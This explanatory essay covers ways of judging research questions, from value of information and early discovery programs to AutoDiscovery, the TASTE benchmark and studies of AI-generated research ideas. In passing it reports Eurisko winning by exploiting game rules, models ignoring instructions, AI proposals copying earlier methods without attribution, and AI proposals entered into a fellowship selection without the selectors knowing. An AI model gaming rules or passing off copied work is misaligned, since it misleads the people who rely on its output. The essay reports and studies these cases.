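Suppose a company is 99% sure that a new drug is safe. Selling a safe drug would earn it $10 million, and selling a harmful one would cost it $500 million. If it had to decide now, it would sell, because the expected payoff is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = $4.9 million. But it could first run a trial with the same error rates as the experiment above, which comes out clean 90% of the time for a safe drug and 10% of the time for a harmful one. After a bad result, the chance of harm would be 8.3% and selling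 would lose $32.5 million on average, so the company would drop the drug. Running the trial and acting on the result has an expected payoff of 0.891 × 10 − 0.001 × 500 = $8.41 million. The trial is therefore worth up to $3.51 million, although it yields only 0.025 bits of information.

The company also has two package designs, equally likely to be the better one, and choosing the better design would earn an extra $100,000. A market test that is right 90% of the time yields 0.53 bits of information. It raises the chance of choosing the better design from 50% to 90%, which is worth $40,000. The drug trial is worth nearly 90 times as much.

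Payoffs can also make an informative answer worthless. If selling a harmful drug would cost the company only $50 million, it would still expect to make $5 million by selling after a bad result. It would sell whatever the trial found, so the trial would be worth nothing to the company, even though it would provide the same number of bits.

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when experiments can be ranked without considering payoffs. One experiment is at least as useful as a second to every decision-maker only if someone could reproduce the second's results by adding noise to the first's. Few pairs of research questions are related this way. For the rest, two people with identical beliefs can reasonably rank the questions differently because they have different decisions to make. This may partly explain why experienced scientists disagree about what makes a question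 good.

### Programs with rules for what is interesting

Both measures need somebody to supply the candidates. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat tried to have a program produce its own, using written rules for what makes an idea interesting. His Automated Mathematician, or AM, worked on short programs in the language Lisp, each standing for a mathematical concept. For example, a program that checked whether two lists were the same length stood for equality of numbers. AM made new concepts by altering these programs, and hundreds of rules based on how mathematicians work guided which concepts it extended. It kept an agenda of tasks and repeatedly carried out the one at the top. Lenat reported that AM rediscovered that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. He also credited it with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

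It is unclear how much of this AM did alone. Ritchie and Hanna examined the published rules in 1984 and found that some relied on terms such as "structurally similar" that Lenat had not defined. Another rule raised the priority of any concept the user had recently mentioned, so Lenat's own interests could steer the search. In a 1984 paper with John Seely Brown, Lenat conceded that any program producing enough short pieces of Lisp would produce some that an observer could read as sophisticated mathematics.

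AM was also confined to one field. Its successor, Eurisko, could change its own rules, but Lenat said nothing good came of it for five years. After he changed how it represented its rules, it had some success designing computer chips, and in 1981 it designed the fleet that won the US championship of Traveller, a game of space battles. It won again in 1982 after finding that the rules let players destroy their own ships. Because a game has a winner, Lenat could tell which of Eurisko's ideas were good without judging them himself. But he still had to encode knowledge of each field by hand, and his frustration with this led him to Cyc, a project to build a large store of such knowledge.

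Siemion Fajtlowicz's 1984 program Graffiti used a much narrower definition of what was interesting and was more useful to working mathematicians. It made conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. An invariant is a number that describes a graph, such as its number of lines. *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023) describes how Graffiti proposed inequalities between invariants, for instance that one is never larger than the sum of two others, and discarded any that failed for a graph in its database.

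This left a huge number of statements that held for every graph in the database but were of no use to mathematicians. A program that Wang wrote in the late 1950s had the same problem, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* (2024). Fajtlowicz's solution was a filter called the Dalmatian heuristic, which keeps a new conjecture only if it gives a stronger bound than all the earlier ones for at least one graph in the database. Suppose an invariant equals 5 for some graph, and the best lower bound from the existing conjectures is 3. A new conjecture that gives a lower bound of 4 passes. The program rejects a conjecture that gives only 3, unless it improves on the existing bounds for another graph.

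Graffiti was the first program whose conjectures led to published mathematical research, and *The Optimist* (2024) counts dozens of papers in graph theory and mathematical chemistry that drew on its conjectures. *Automated conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (2024) says Fajtlowicz meant the program as an empirical test of whether machines can discover mathematics. It did well on that narrow point, but people gave it the invariants, often ones that mathematicians were already studying, and mathematicians decided which conjectures deserved a proof. The filter can show that a conjecture adds to what is on the list, but not that the invariant is worth knowing about.

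### AutoDiscovery and Bayesian surprise

AutoDiscovery, from the non-profit research institute Ai2 and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, takes a dataset and a description of it, but needs no research question. It looks for results that change a language model's beliefs. The measure of change is Bayesian surprise:

BS = Σ p(θ | y) log₂ [p(θ | y) / p(θ)]

Bayesian surprise compares the probabilities after a result with those before it. In the earlier example where A was 99% likely, a positive result has a Bayesian surprise of 0.009 bits and a negative one 0.15 bits. Weighting these by how often they occur gives 0.025 bits again, so expected information gain is the Bayesian surprise a scientist should expect before seeing the result.

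In *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), one language-model agent proposes an analysis of the data, and another states a hypothesis about what it will show. Other agents write and run the code, interpret the output and check that the analysis tested the hypothesis. To measure the model's belief, the program asks it 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, then shows it the results and asks another 30 times.

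The program adds one imaginary vote for each side when it calculates a belief. For the final belief, it pools the model's answers from before and after seeing the evidence. If 6 of the 30 answers were "true" beforehand and all 30 were afterwards, the average belief rises from 7/32, or 0.22, to 37/62, or 0.60, and the finding counts as a surprise because the average has crossed 0.5. Pooling is necessary because the later answers alone don't reflect the model's earlier belief. In one check, GPT-4o's belief that health predicts lifespan fell from 0.96 to 0.51 when it was given 25 facts for the hypothesis and 25 against, whereas the pooled estimate was 0.74.

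Under the original rule, a nearly complete reversal might not count. If all 30 answers beforehand were "false" and 29 afterwards were "true", the average would be only 0.48, too low to count. In February 2026 the developers made the reward grow with the size of the shift and let researchers give the new evidence more weight.

The program arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new one builds on the results along its branch. To decide where to add the next, it gives each hypothesis a score:

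(surprises on its branch ÷ tests on its branch) + C √(2 ln N ÷ n)

N is the number of tests on the parent's branch, n is the number on the hypothesis's own branch, and C is a constant the developers choose. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours those the program has hardly tried. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, is common in game-playing programs. With 500 tests on each of 21 datasets, it found 5–29% more surprises than simpler searches.

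AutoDiscovery therefore scores a question only after answering it, and uses those scores to guess which neighbouring questions will score well. This works because each test averages about 75 seconds. The method would be of little use to a scientist choosing between projects that each take three years.

The developers also wanted to know whether the hypotheses would surprise people. They compared Bayesian surprise with three rewards based on asking the model whether a hypothesis is surprising, interesting or useful. Three people rated each of 1,620 hypotheses. The average scores below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

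| What guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked if surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked if interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked if useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise was far better at finding what people didn't expect, but people found the results no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues think interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure this way. The choice of raters may also help explain the result. The paper calls them domain experts, but they were people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. They typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis, which is probably enough time to say whether it sounds true but too little to judge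 whether it matters.

Many of the surprises were also repeats. The model's prior belief came from its training, and the program did not update it with what the search had already found. If the program found, against expectation, that larger classes go with better maths scores, it could count the same result for reading as another surprise. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief, and the number of surprises fell by about 37%. Human experts agreed that earlier findings were relevant to 13 of 44 supposed surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

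Rewarding only the surprises that remained didn't help the search find more of them. The number it found rose by about 31% once the program also discarded near-duplicates, skipped hypotheses that earlier findings had made easier to guess, and favoured those least like anything it had tested. The researchers warn that this could make the program pass over a hypothesis worth revisiting with better evidence.

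Some of AutoDiscovery's findings have held up outside the program. Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) describes an early case in breast cancer data, where the model's belief that mutations in two particular genes seldom occur together rose from 0.50 to 0.82. In August, Ai2 (2026) announced a more important finding, that invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer that doctors thought immunotherapy could not treat, shows stronger signs of immune activity than they had recognised. Researchers confirmed this in a second group of patients and in tumour samples. The result makes it worth asking whether immunotherapy works for this cancer, which accounts for roughly 15% of US breast cancer diagnoses, but doesn't yet show that it does. The researchers had chosen the cancer data, and they decided which findings to follow up.

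Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* reports mixed results from students at the University of Washington. One group found a correlation suggesting that routine tests of a battery's health may wear it out. Another gave the program data on 24,000 simulated nuclear reactors. About half its hypotheses were illogical, and none were worth pursuing. The students thought the model's expectations were based on real measurements, so results counted as surprising because of differences between simulated and real data. With real reactor data, the program produced about 15 possible leads, which the students had to check for plausibility and against published work.

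### Training a model to ask what it is missing

*Asking the Right Question*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a method that trains models directly to ask questions. In this method, called Chain-of-Questions, a model writes questions about what it doesn't know and what it is assuming before it tries to solve a problem. The method did better on science, mathematics and coding benchmarks than step-by-step reasoning with the same amount of text. Training in one field also improved the model's questions on chemistry problems, although it had no chemistry training.

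The transfer to chemistry is evidence that breaking uncertainty into questions is partly a general skill that models can learn. But the benchmarks supplied the main problem each time, and someone who is good at asking what is missing from a given problem may still choose dull problems.

### What the measures leave out

Expected information gain only measures how well an experiment would separate hypotheses that somebody has listed. An immunologist in the 1990s might have thought that either the length of lab-made mRNA or its sequence of letters caused the inflammation. Experiments that varied the length would have scored well. Chemically modifying the letters, as Karikó and Weissman later did, would have scored close to zero, because neither hypothesis covered modification and both predicted the same result. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as its model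 of the experiment, and say that rules of thumb can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

Language models can help fill this gap. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and Choi, 2026), a language model proposes families of equations to explain some data, and a separate program fits them and picks the next experiment by expected information gain. The program then reports where the equations fit badly so that the language model can propose new ones. The method predicted results more accurately than other language-model methods on four benchmarks and more often recovered the exact equation. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), an agent similarly keeps an explicit record of current knowledge and open questions, and revises it as evidence arrives. So the limitation of a fixed list of hypotheses is probably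 temporary, though people still decide which system the program should study.

Trivial questions are harder to deal with. Whether a mouse has an odd or even number of hairs is a 1-bit question, and counting them would yield nearly twice as much information as the experiment that picks the correct one of two equally likely theories 90% of the time. Bayesian surprise has the same weakness, since an unexpected result can be a quirk of one dataset. The value of information would correctly be zero for the mouse question, because nobody's decision depends on the number of hairs.

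But that calculation needs a list of decisions and their payoffs. Although a drug company can write one, nobody could have done so in 1956 for the chickens that failed to make antibodies, because the decisions that made the finding important depended on later immunology. Whoever supplies the hypotheses and payoffs has already solved much of what Battleday and Gershman call the hard problem.

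## How well scientists and models recognise a promising question

No formula can yet score research questions in general, so most tests of a model's research taste compare its choices among proposals with those of experts. This works only if the experts agree with one another, and they agree less than many scientists would expect.

### How far experts agree

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice measured how consistently reviewers judge papers. In 2014 they sent a random tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

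Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. The two sets of reviewers disagreed on 23% of them, while random decisions would have produced disagreement on 35%. Again, a different set of reviewers would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. The reviewers agreed least on which papers to highlight. One set chose 29 and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

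Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for harsh and generous reviewers, about half of the variation in scores reflected opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. Scores correlated with citation counts seven years later among rejected papers but not among accepted ones, so the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at picking out the best.

All these reviewers could see the results. Grant reviewers judge work that nobody has done yet, so their position is more like that of someone choosing a research question. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) draws on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, was only 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the usual three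 to five reviews raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65, and reaching 0.75, a common threshold for "good", would take at least eight reviewers. Specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, although the researchers had expected them to agree more.

Agreement also depends on how much the proposals differ. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had scientists review 25 applications that the US National Institutes of Health had already funded, and found no agreement. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, show that grant review isn't arbitrary, although other researchers had taken this result as proof that it was. If every application is good, the differences between them are small compared with the noise in the scores, so measured agreement can easily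 fall to zero. Over the full range of applications, Erosheva and colleagues estimate reliability above 0.6.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* found a similar pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed about funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance explains part of this gap, since reviewers who turn down most applications will agree on many rejections anyway. Still, a scientist choosing a project has usually discarded the weak options already and must choose among strong ones, where experts agree least.

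This causes two problems for any test that scores a model against experts. First, even a model with perfect judgement would get a middling score, because some of the experts' answers are wrong. Second, agreement doesn't guarantee that anyone is right. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly.

### How Anthropic built TASTE

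Baig and colleagues dealt with the first problem by looking for comparisons on which researchers were likely to agree. Their benchmark of AI safety proposals, TASTE, which Anthropic published in August 2026, started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, inferred questions that could have motivated these proposals, such as why defences against malicious instructions do well on benchmarks but fail in real use. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45 in total. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automated filtering cut these to three per question. One step favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones. The final set contained 135 proposals, all written by AI.

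Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each set of three proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other. Before the discussions, these researchers agreed 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time when the first researcher in the comparison was strongly confident, and about half the time otherwise.

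The recorded discussions help explain why agreement was so low. In 17% of 129 disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.

Hesselberg and colleagues warn that discussion can raise agreement through social pressure without improving anyone's judgement. TASTE partly controls for this by comparing partners' scores with those of two researchers in a separate conversation. If one partner had simply given way to the other, their scores should not have moved closer to the other pair's. Among strongly confident researchers, agreement with the other pair rose from 59% to 68% after discussion, while averaging the partners' original scores did not raise it.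 But these percentages come from only 70 and 58 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance.

Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

To estimate human performance, they took a score for each proposal from researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. It was the one the first researcher preferred 77% of the time. This figure depends somewhat on which pairs they dropped to enforce the limit, and dropping pairs at random gave figures from 70% to 82%. Their summary also reports 83% for the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

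It is possible to put the earlier studies on roughly the same scale. If two judges' scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that they put two random items in the same order is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

| Who judged | What they compared | Agreement on which is better |
|---|---|---|
| Two Norwegian grant reviewers | Any two applications | 56–59% (calculated) |
| Two NeurIPS committees in 2021 | Any two papers | 70% (calculated) |
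| Two co-authors | Papers they wrote together | About 67% |
| Two AI safety researchers, before discussion | Proposals for the same question | 53% |
| The same, after discussion, if one is strongly confident | Proposals for the same question | 68% |
| The same, for the final TASTE pairs | Proposals that one of them scored at least two points apart | 77% |

TASTE's researchers were therefore not unusually consistent. Much of the 77% comes from choosing pairs in which somebody had judged one proposal clearly better.

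### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest at 41%. Because the test used so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Given that margin, Fable 5 only just beat guessing, and no other model clearly did.

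The ranking of the models is even less informative, because a model's score can change with the instructions. Opus 5 scored 51% in the main test, where each model had to predict what a particular researcher would prefer, but 62% when told to give its own judgement.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, close to the researchers' 76%. On the 18 pairs that answered the same question, it scored 31%, while the researchers scored 82%. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question most directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these 18 pairs by an average of 17 points. The tendency looks like a result of training models to follow instructions, and developers could probably correct it. But hiding the question also lowered Fable 5's score on the other pairs from 69%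 to 61%, so the 69% may overstate its ability.

Four proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs, so the results depend heavily on what people thought of those four. Without them, only 52 pairs remain, and the researchers' lead over Fable 5 shrinks from 17 points to about eight (about 70% against 62%).

The developers also asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and newer. The models' judgements of importance closely matched their own overall preferences but hardly matched the researchers'. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models judged newer, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51, yet the models gave novelty almost no weight in their own choices. The models could apparently detect a quality that the researchers valued but did not act on it, which is a much smaller defect than being unable to detect it. However, the repeated proposals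 make these correlations uncertain too.

### What a score of 60% means

A model that scores 60% on TASTE isn't necessarily right 60% of the time, because some of the labels are wrong. Suppose that each pair has a right answer and that two researchers, judging independently, each find it with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

This gives p ≈ 0.87, so a researcher would be right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would also score only 87% on the benchmark, because it would disagree with every wrong label. If a model is right with probability q, it agrees with the labels when

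pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.60

This gives q ≈ 0.64. On these assumptions, the best model is right about 64% of the time and a researcher about 87%.

The calculation assumes the researchers are equally accurate, but TASTE's filtering makes that unlikely. The labels come from people who were strongly confident and had talked the proposals over. The scores used to check them could come from researchers with any level of confidence, and a different person often scored each proposal. If the labels were right 95% of the time, the same agreement would mean the checking scores were right about 80% of the time and the model about 61%, which would still put the researchers well ahead.

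The assumption of independence is more doubtful. All ten researchers came from a fellowship and a research centre that both specialise in AI safety, and they may share blind spots, which would raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another 27, so a model could also lose points because its choices differ from two people's tastes. The developers kept only pairs with a large gap in scores, so the 87% is weak evidence about accuracy on close calls. The same formula, applied to the 53% agreement before discussion, gives an accuracy of only about 62% for a researcher working alone. That is close to the model's 64%, but the researchers' pairs were different and probably harder, so the figures don't show that the two are equally accurate.

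Critics of the benchmark have also objected that neither side had enough time or context for a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The models answered from a single prompt without discussion, although discussion had helped raise the researchers' agreement above chance. More accurately, then, Fable 5 did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals in pairs. More reasoning does seem to help Fable 5, which scored 48% with little reasoning before its answer and 60% with the maximum, but most other models did not improve in the same way.

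People might also do better with more time, but there is probably a limit. The co-authors in the NeurIPS survey knew their own papers better than any reviewer could, yet they disagreed about which paper was better roughly a third of the time.

### Choosing where a project should go next

TASTE's proposals are not tied to an ongoing project, but scientists usually choose a question in the middle of one. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested this kind of choice with 80 pairs of next steps based on 19 recent machine-learning papers. The model reads a project's goal and its results so far, then picks between a next step suggested in the project's own paper and one from a similar paper. In one example, a project has trained AI agents to search biomedical papers. The researchers wanted to give the agents tools that scientists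 use, such as one for following citations. The alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

Models often favour an option because of its position, so each of the eight models compared every pair in both orders. Trehan and Chopra counted a match only if the model chose the authors' option both times, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Scores ranged from 45% for Llama 4 Maverick to 67.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

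They also ran a small pilot in which ten people chose the authors' option 61% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, because each person saw a pair in only one order, which made chance 50%. Giving a model half a point whenever it chose the authors' option in one order but not the other puts the scores on the same scale. The models' scores then range from 55% to 76%, and six of the eight are above the human figure.

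That doesn't show that the models have better taste. The people answered only 23 of the 80 pairs and could skip any they found unclear. Most had no degree beyond a bachelor's. They gave only 95 answers, so the margin of error is around ten points.

It is also unclear whether matching the authors' choice shows good taste. Trehan and Chopra say the other option could be the better one. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' option was closer to the project description in wording and topic. A program that always picked the more similar option would therefore have scored 80%, better than every model, without any judgement about research.

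The models tended to reject the same suggestions. In 24 pairs, at least four of the eight models chose the other option over the authors' suggestion in both orders of presentation. If each model had disagreed with the authors independently and at the same average rate, this would have happened in about 11 pairs. In 35 of the 169 cases where a model firmly disagreed with the authors, it chose to test the method at a larger scale or in new settings, while the authors favoured improving the method or putting it to use. The reverse never happened, although the authors may rarely have suggested that kind of test. These shared preferences might be mistakes, or the models might be right about some of the pairs. Either way, if many laboratories took advice from such models, they could end up making the same choices.

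### Predicting citations

TastyBench, a test from 2025, uses citations in place of expert opinion. Its developers collected papers published in early 2024 about training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They kept 38 that had at least 20 citations and proposed new algorithms for reasoning, mathematics or coding. They then ranked these by how quickly each gained citations in its first 15 months.

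A language model summarised the core idea of each paper from its abstract. Other models compared the ideas in pairs, and the developers turned the results into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A model's score was the correlation between its ranking and the papers' ranking by citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even with instructions aimed at predicting citations. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 only when it could read the full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results.

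The developers concluded that these models did not have superhuman research taste, but declined to say they were worse than people, because no people had taken the test. People might well have failed it too, since the NeurIPS reviewers read entire papers and their scores for the accepted ones were still unrelated to later citations. Every paper in TastyBench had already done fairly well, so the benchmark has the same narrow range of quality that produced zero agreement among grant reviewers. Trehan and Chopra add that citations reflect the authors' fame and the journal's prestige more than the quality of the research, a problem that also affects the AI judges other groups have fine-tuned on citation records.

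### From recognising to producing

For an AI system, recognising good proposals is closely linked to producing them, because it can write many proposals quickly and keep the best. Suppose that a model writes 80 proposals whose quality follows a bell curve. If a judge picks the better proposal in about 64% of random pairs, its top choice will on average be about one standard deviation better than the typical proposal. That advantage rises to about 2.2 standard deviations with a judge that is right 87% of the time, and about 2.4 with a perfect judge. Even weak judgement is therefore useful, and better judgement would improve the ideas that the system puts forward. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a judge that scores 64% on TASTE's clear-cut pairs would do worse on random ones.

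A better judge can't help if nobody has written a good proposal, so recognising good questions is not enough to produce them.

TASTE also shows that a model can produce a good proposal without being able to recognise one. Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal in the benchmark but scored only 45% as a judge. About 14% of the researchers' ratings of its proposals were a 4 or a 5, which the scale defines as the level of a research fellow on a good day or better. Human proposals helped the model by inspiring most of the questions and guiding the filtering.

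Baig and colleagues also ran a small trial. In December 2025 they used a different AI system to write 40 proposals, picked the best two themselves, and entered them in the selection round for the fellowship without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Two proposals are too few to establish much, and the 37th place was partly due to the researchers' selection from the 40.

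The developers also tried a larger comparison, asking researchers to choose between AI proposals and paraphrased human ones. The AI proposals won about half the time, but the researchers, who did not discuss these proposals, also agreed with one another only about half the time. Judges that inconsistent could have produced a tie even if one side's proposals were much better.

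## How experts rate AI research ideas, before and after they are carried out

An earlier and larger experiment than Baig and colleagues' did find a difference between human and AI proposals. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the specialists' own. A year later the same team had people carry out some of the ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared. Both experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but they are more useful as evidence of how far to trust ratings of untested ideas.

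### Human and AI ideas compared blind

In the 2024 experiment, 49 researchers each chose one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving mathematical reasoning. They had ten days to propose a new prompting method, a way of wording or ordering instructions so that a language model performs better. Each earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. An AI agent wrote a proposal on the same topic for each of theirs. It searched for related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. A third group consisted of 49 AI ideas that one of the study's organisers picked by hand, only 17 of which were also among the agent's own choices.

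A language model then put all the proposals into the same style, and 79 reviewers scored them without knowing where they came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas re-ranked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

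Reviewers agreed with one another only 56% of the time, but across 298 reviews, enough to average out some of the noise, they rated AI ideas clearly higher on novelty. This result held whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation. The lead was modest: if the scores follow a bell curve, a random review of an AI idea would have a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea about five times in eight. Si and colleagues also mention a gap in feasibility in their summary, but it was never statistically significant.

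The human ideas were roughly average for the researchers who wrote them. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The agent chose its best ideas from pools of 4,000, though only about 200 in each pool were distinct. The comparison is therefore a fair test of what an AI system can offer someone who needs an idea next week, but not of whether it can match the question a good scientist settles on after months of thought.

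The reviewers also seem to have rewarded proposals for sounding new. Overall scores correlated with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, argues that the results are easiest to interpret when novelty and feasibility are kept separate.

### Copying that reviewers missed

Reviewers judge novelty mainly against the papers they know. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts to search for existing work that resembled each of 50 AI-written research documents. They counted a document as copied if its method matched an earlier paper's step by step or borrowed heavily from it, and that paper's authors confirmed the match. By this standard, 24% of the documents were copied, or 36% including unconfirmed matches. With only 50 documents, the confirmed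 rate could plausibly be from 14% to 37%.

The experts flagged copying in two of the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. The 2024 reviewers had missed it in both.

Such copying inflates a novelty score because the idea looks new to anyone who hasn't read the source. It may raise the other scores too, since somebody has already developed the idea and perhaps got it through peer review. A language model can reproduce a method from its training data with no record of the source, whereas a researcher who borrows an idea usually knows where it came from and has a reputation to lose.

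A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 24% of the AI ideas in the 2024 study were copies that every reviewer missed, and that they received the average AI novelty score of 5.64 when they deserved a 2. The corrected average would be

5.64 − 0.24 × (5.64 − 2) = 4.77

This is slightly below the human average of 4.84, so the AI would lose its entire lead. That is close to the worst case, because the reviewers did catch some overlap, linking to earlier papers in 80 of the 298 reviews to argue that an idea wasn't new. People also propose things that already exist. If half as many human ideas as AI ideas were unnoticed copies, the AI would keep a lead of about 0.3 points.

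The main objection to the copying study was that it lacked a human comparison. A reviewer for ACL, the conference that later published it, complained that it had no control group, and Pruthi and Gupta (2025) replied that they had added an analysis of human-written papers. The team behind AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for writing entire papers, argued that many of the missing citations were omissions that human authors commonly make. Experts who are told to look for copying may also find too much of it, and authors may be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's. The 24% therefore doesn't show that machines copy more than people do, though it does show that a blind review for novelty can miss a source that a deliberate search would find.

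### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, took ideas from the first experiment and randomly assigned them to 43 researchers, who carried out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. The researchers chose their topics but not their ideas, and didn't know who had written the ideas. Each had three months and spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects blind.

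| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the ideas were carried out, experts' scores for AI ideas fell by 1.05 points on novelty, 1.76 on excitement, 1.88 on effectiveness and 1.98 overall. Scores for human ideas barely changed, apart from a drop of 0.63 overall. The drop was significantly larger for AI ideas on all four measures. AI ideas also ended up with lower scores than human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

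Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, but reviewers of the completed projects could check the results. One of them gave a low score to an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it hardly improved on simply prompting the model to be empathetic. Seeing the results also helped reviewers notice problems that the first reviewers had mostly overlooked, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures of success and the cost of computing.

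Some AI proposals also called for more work than could be done in a three-month project. One suggested recruiting native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers in several languages, and a reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer listed that as a weakness. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations in this way from six AI ideas but from no human ideas. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

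The drop in novelty scores is odd, because carrying out an idea should not make it less new. Part of the drop might be due to copying that reviewers missed at first but could see more easily in a full paper. The first reviewers may also have mistaken unfamiliar wording for an unfamiliar idea. Si and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Luck probably exaggerated the gap. Before anyone carried them out, the 24 AI ideas had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while all the AI ideas in the first experiment averaged 5.48 (5.57 for those re-ranked by a person). The 19 human ideas had scored 4.83, below the average of 5.10 for all the human ideas. Chance differences like these tend to shrink when someone rates the ideas again, which would lower the AI scores and raise the human ones. Effectiveness scores fell 1.83 points more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and chance could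 explain up to 0.8 points of that, or less than half. It hardly affects the novelty scores.

Differences in effort could also have contributed, since people spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one. But reviewers thought the two groups had followed the original ideas equally closely and written equally good code.

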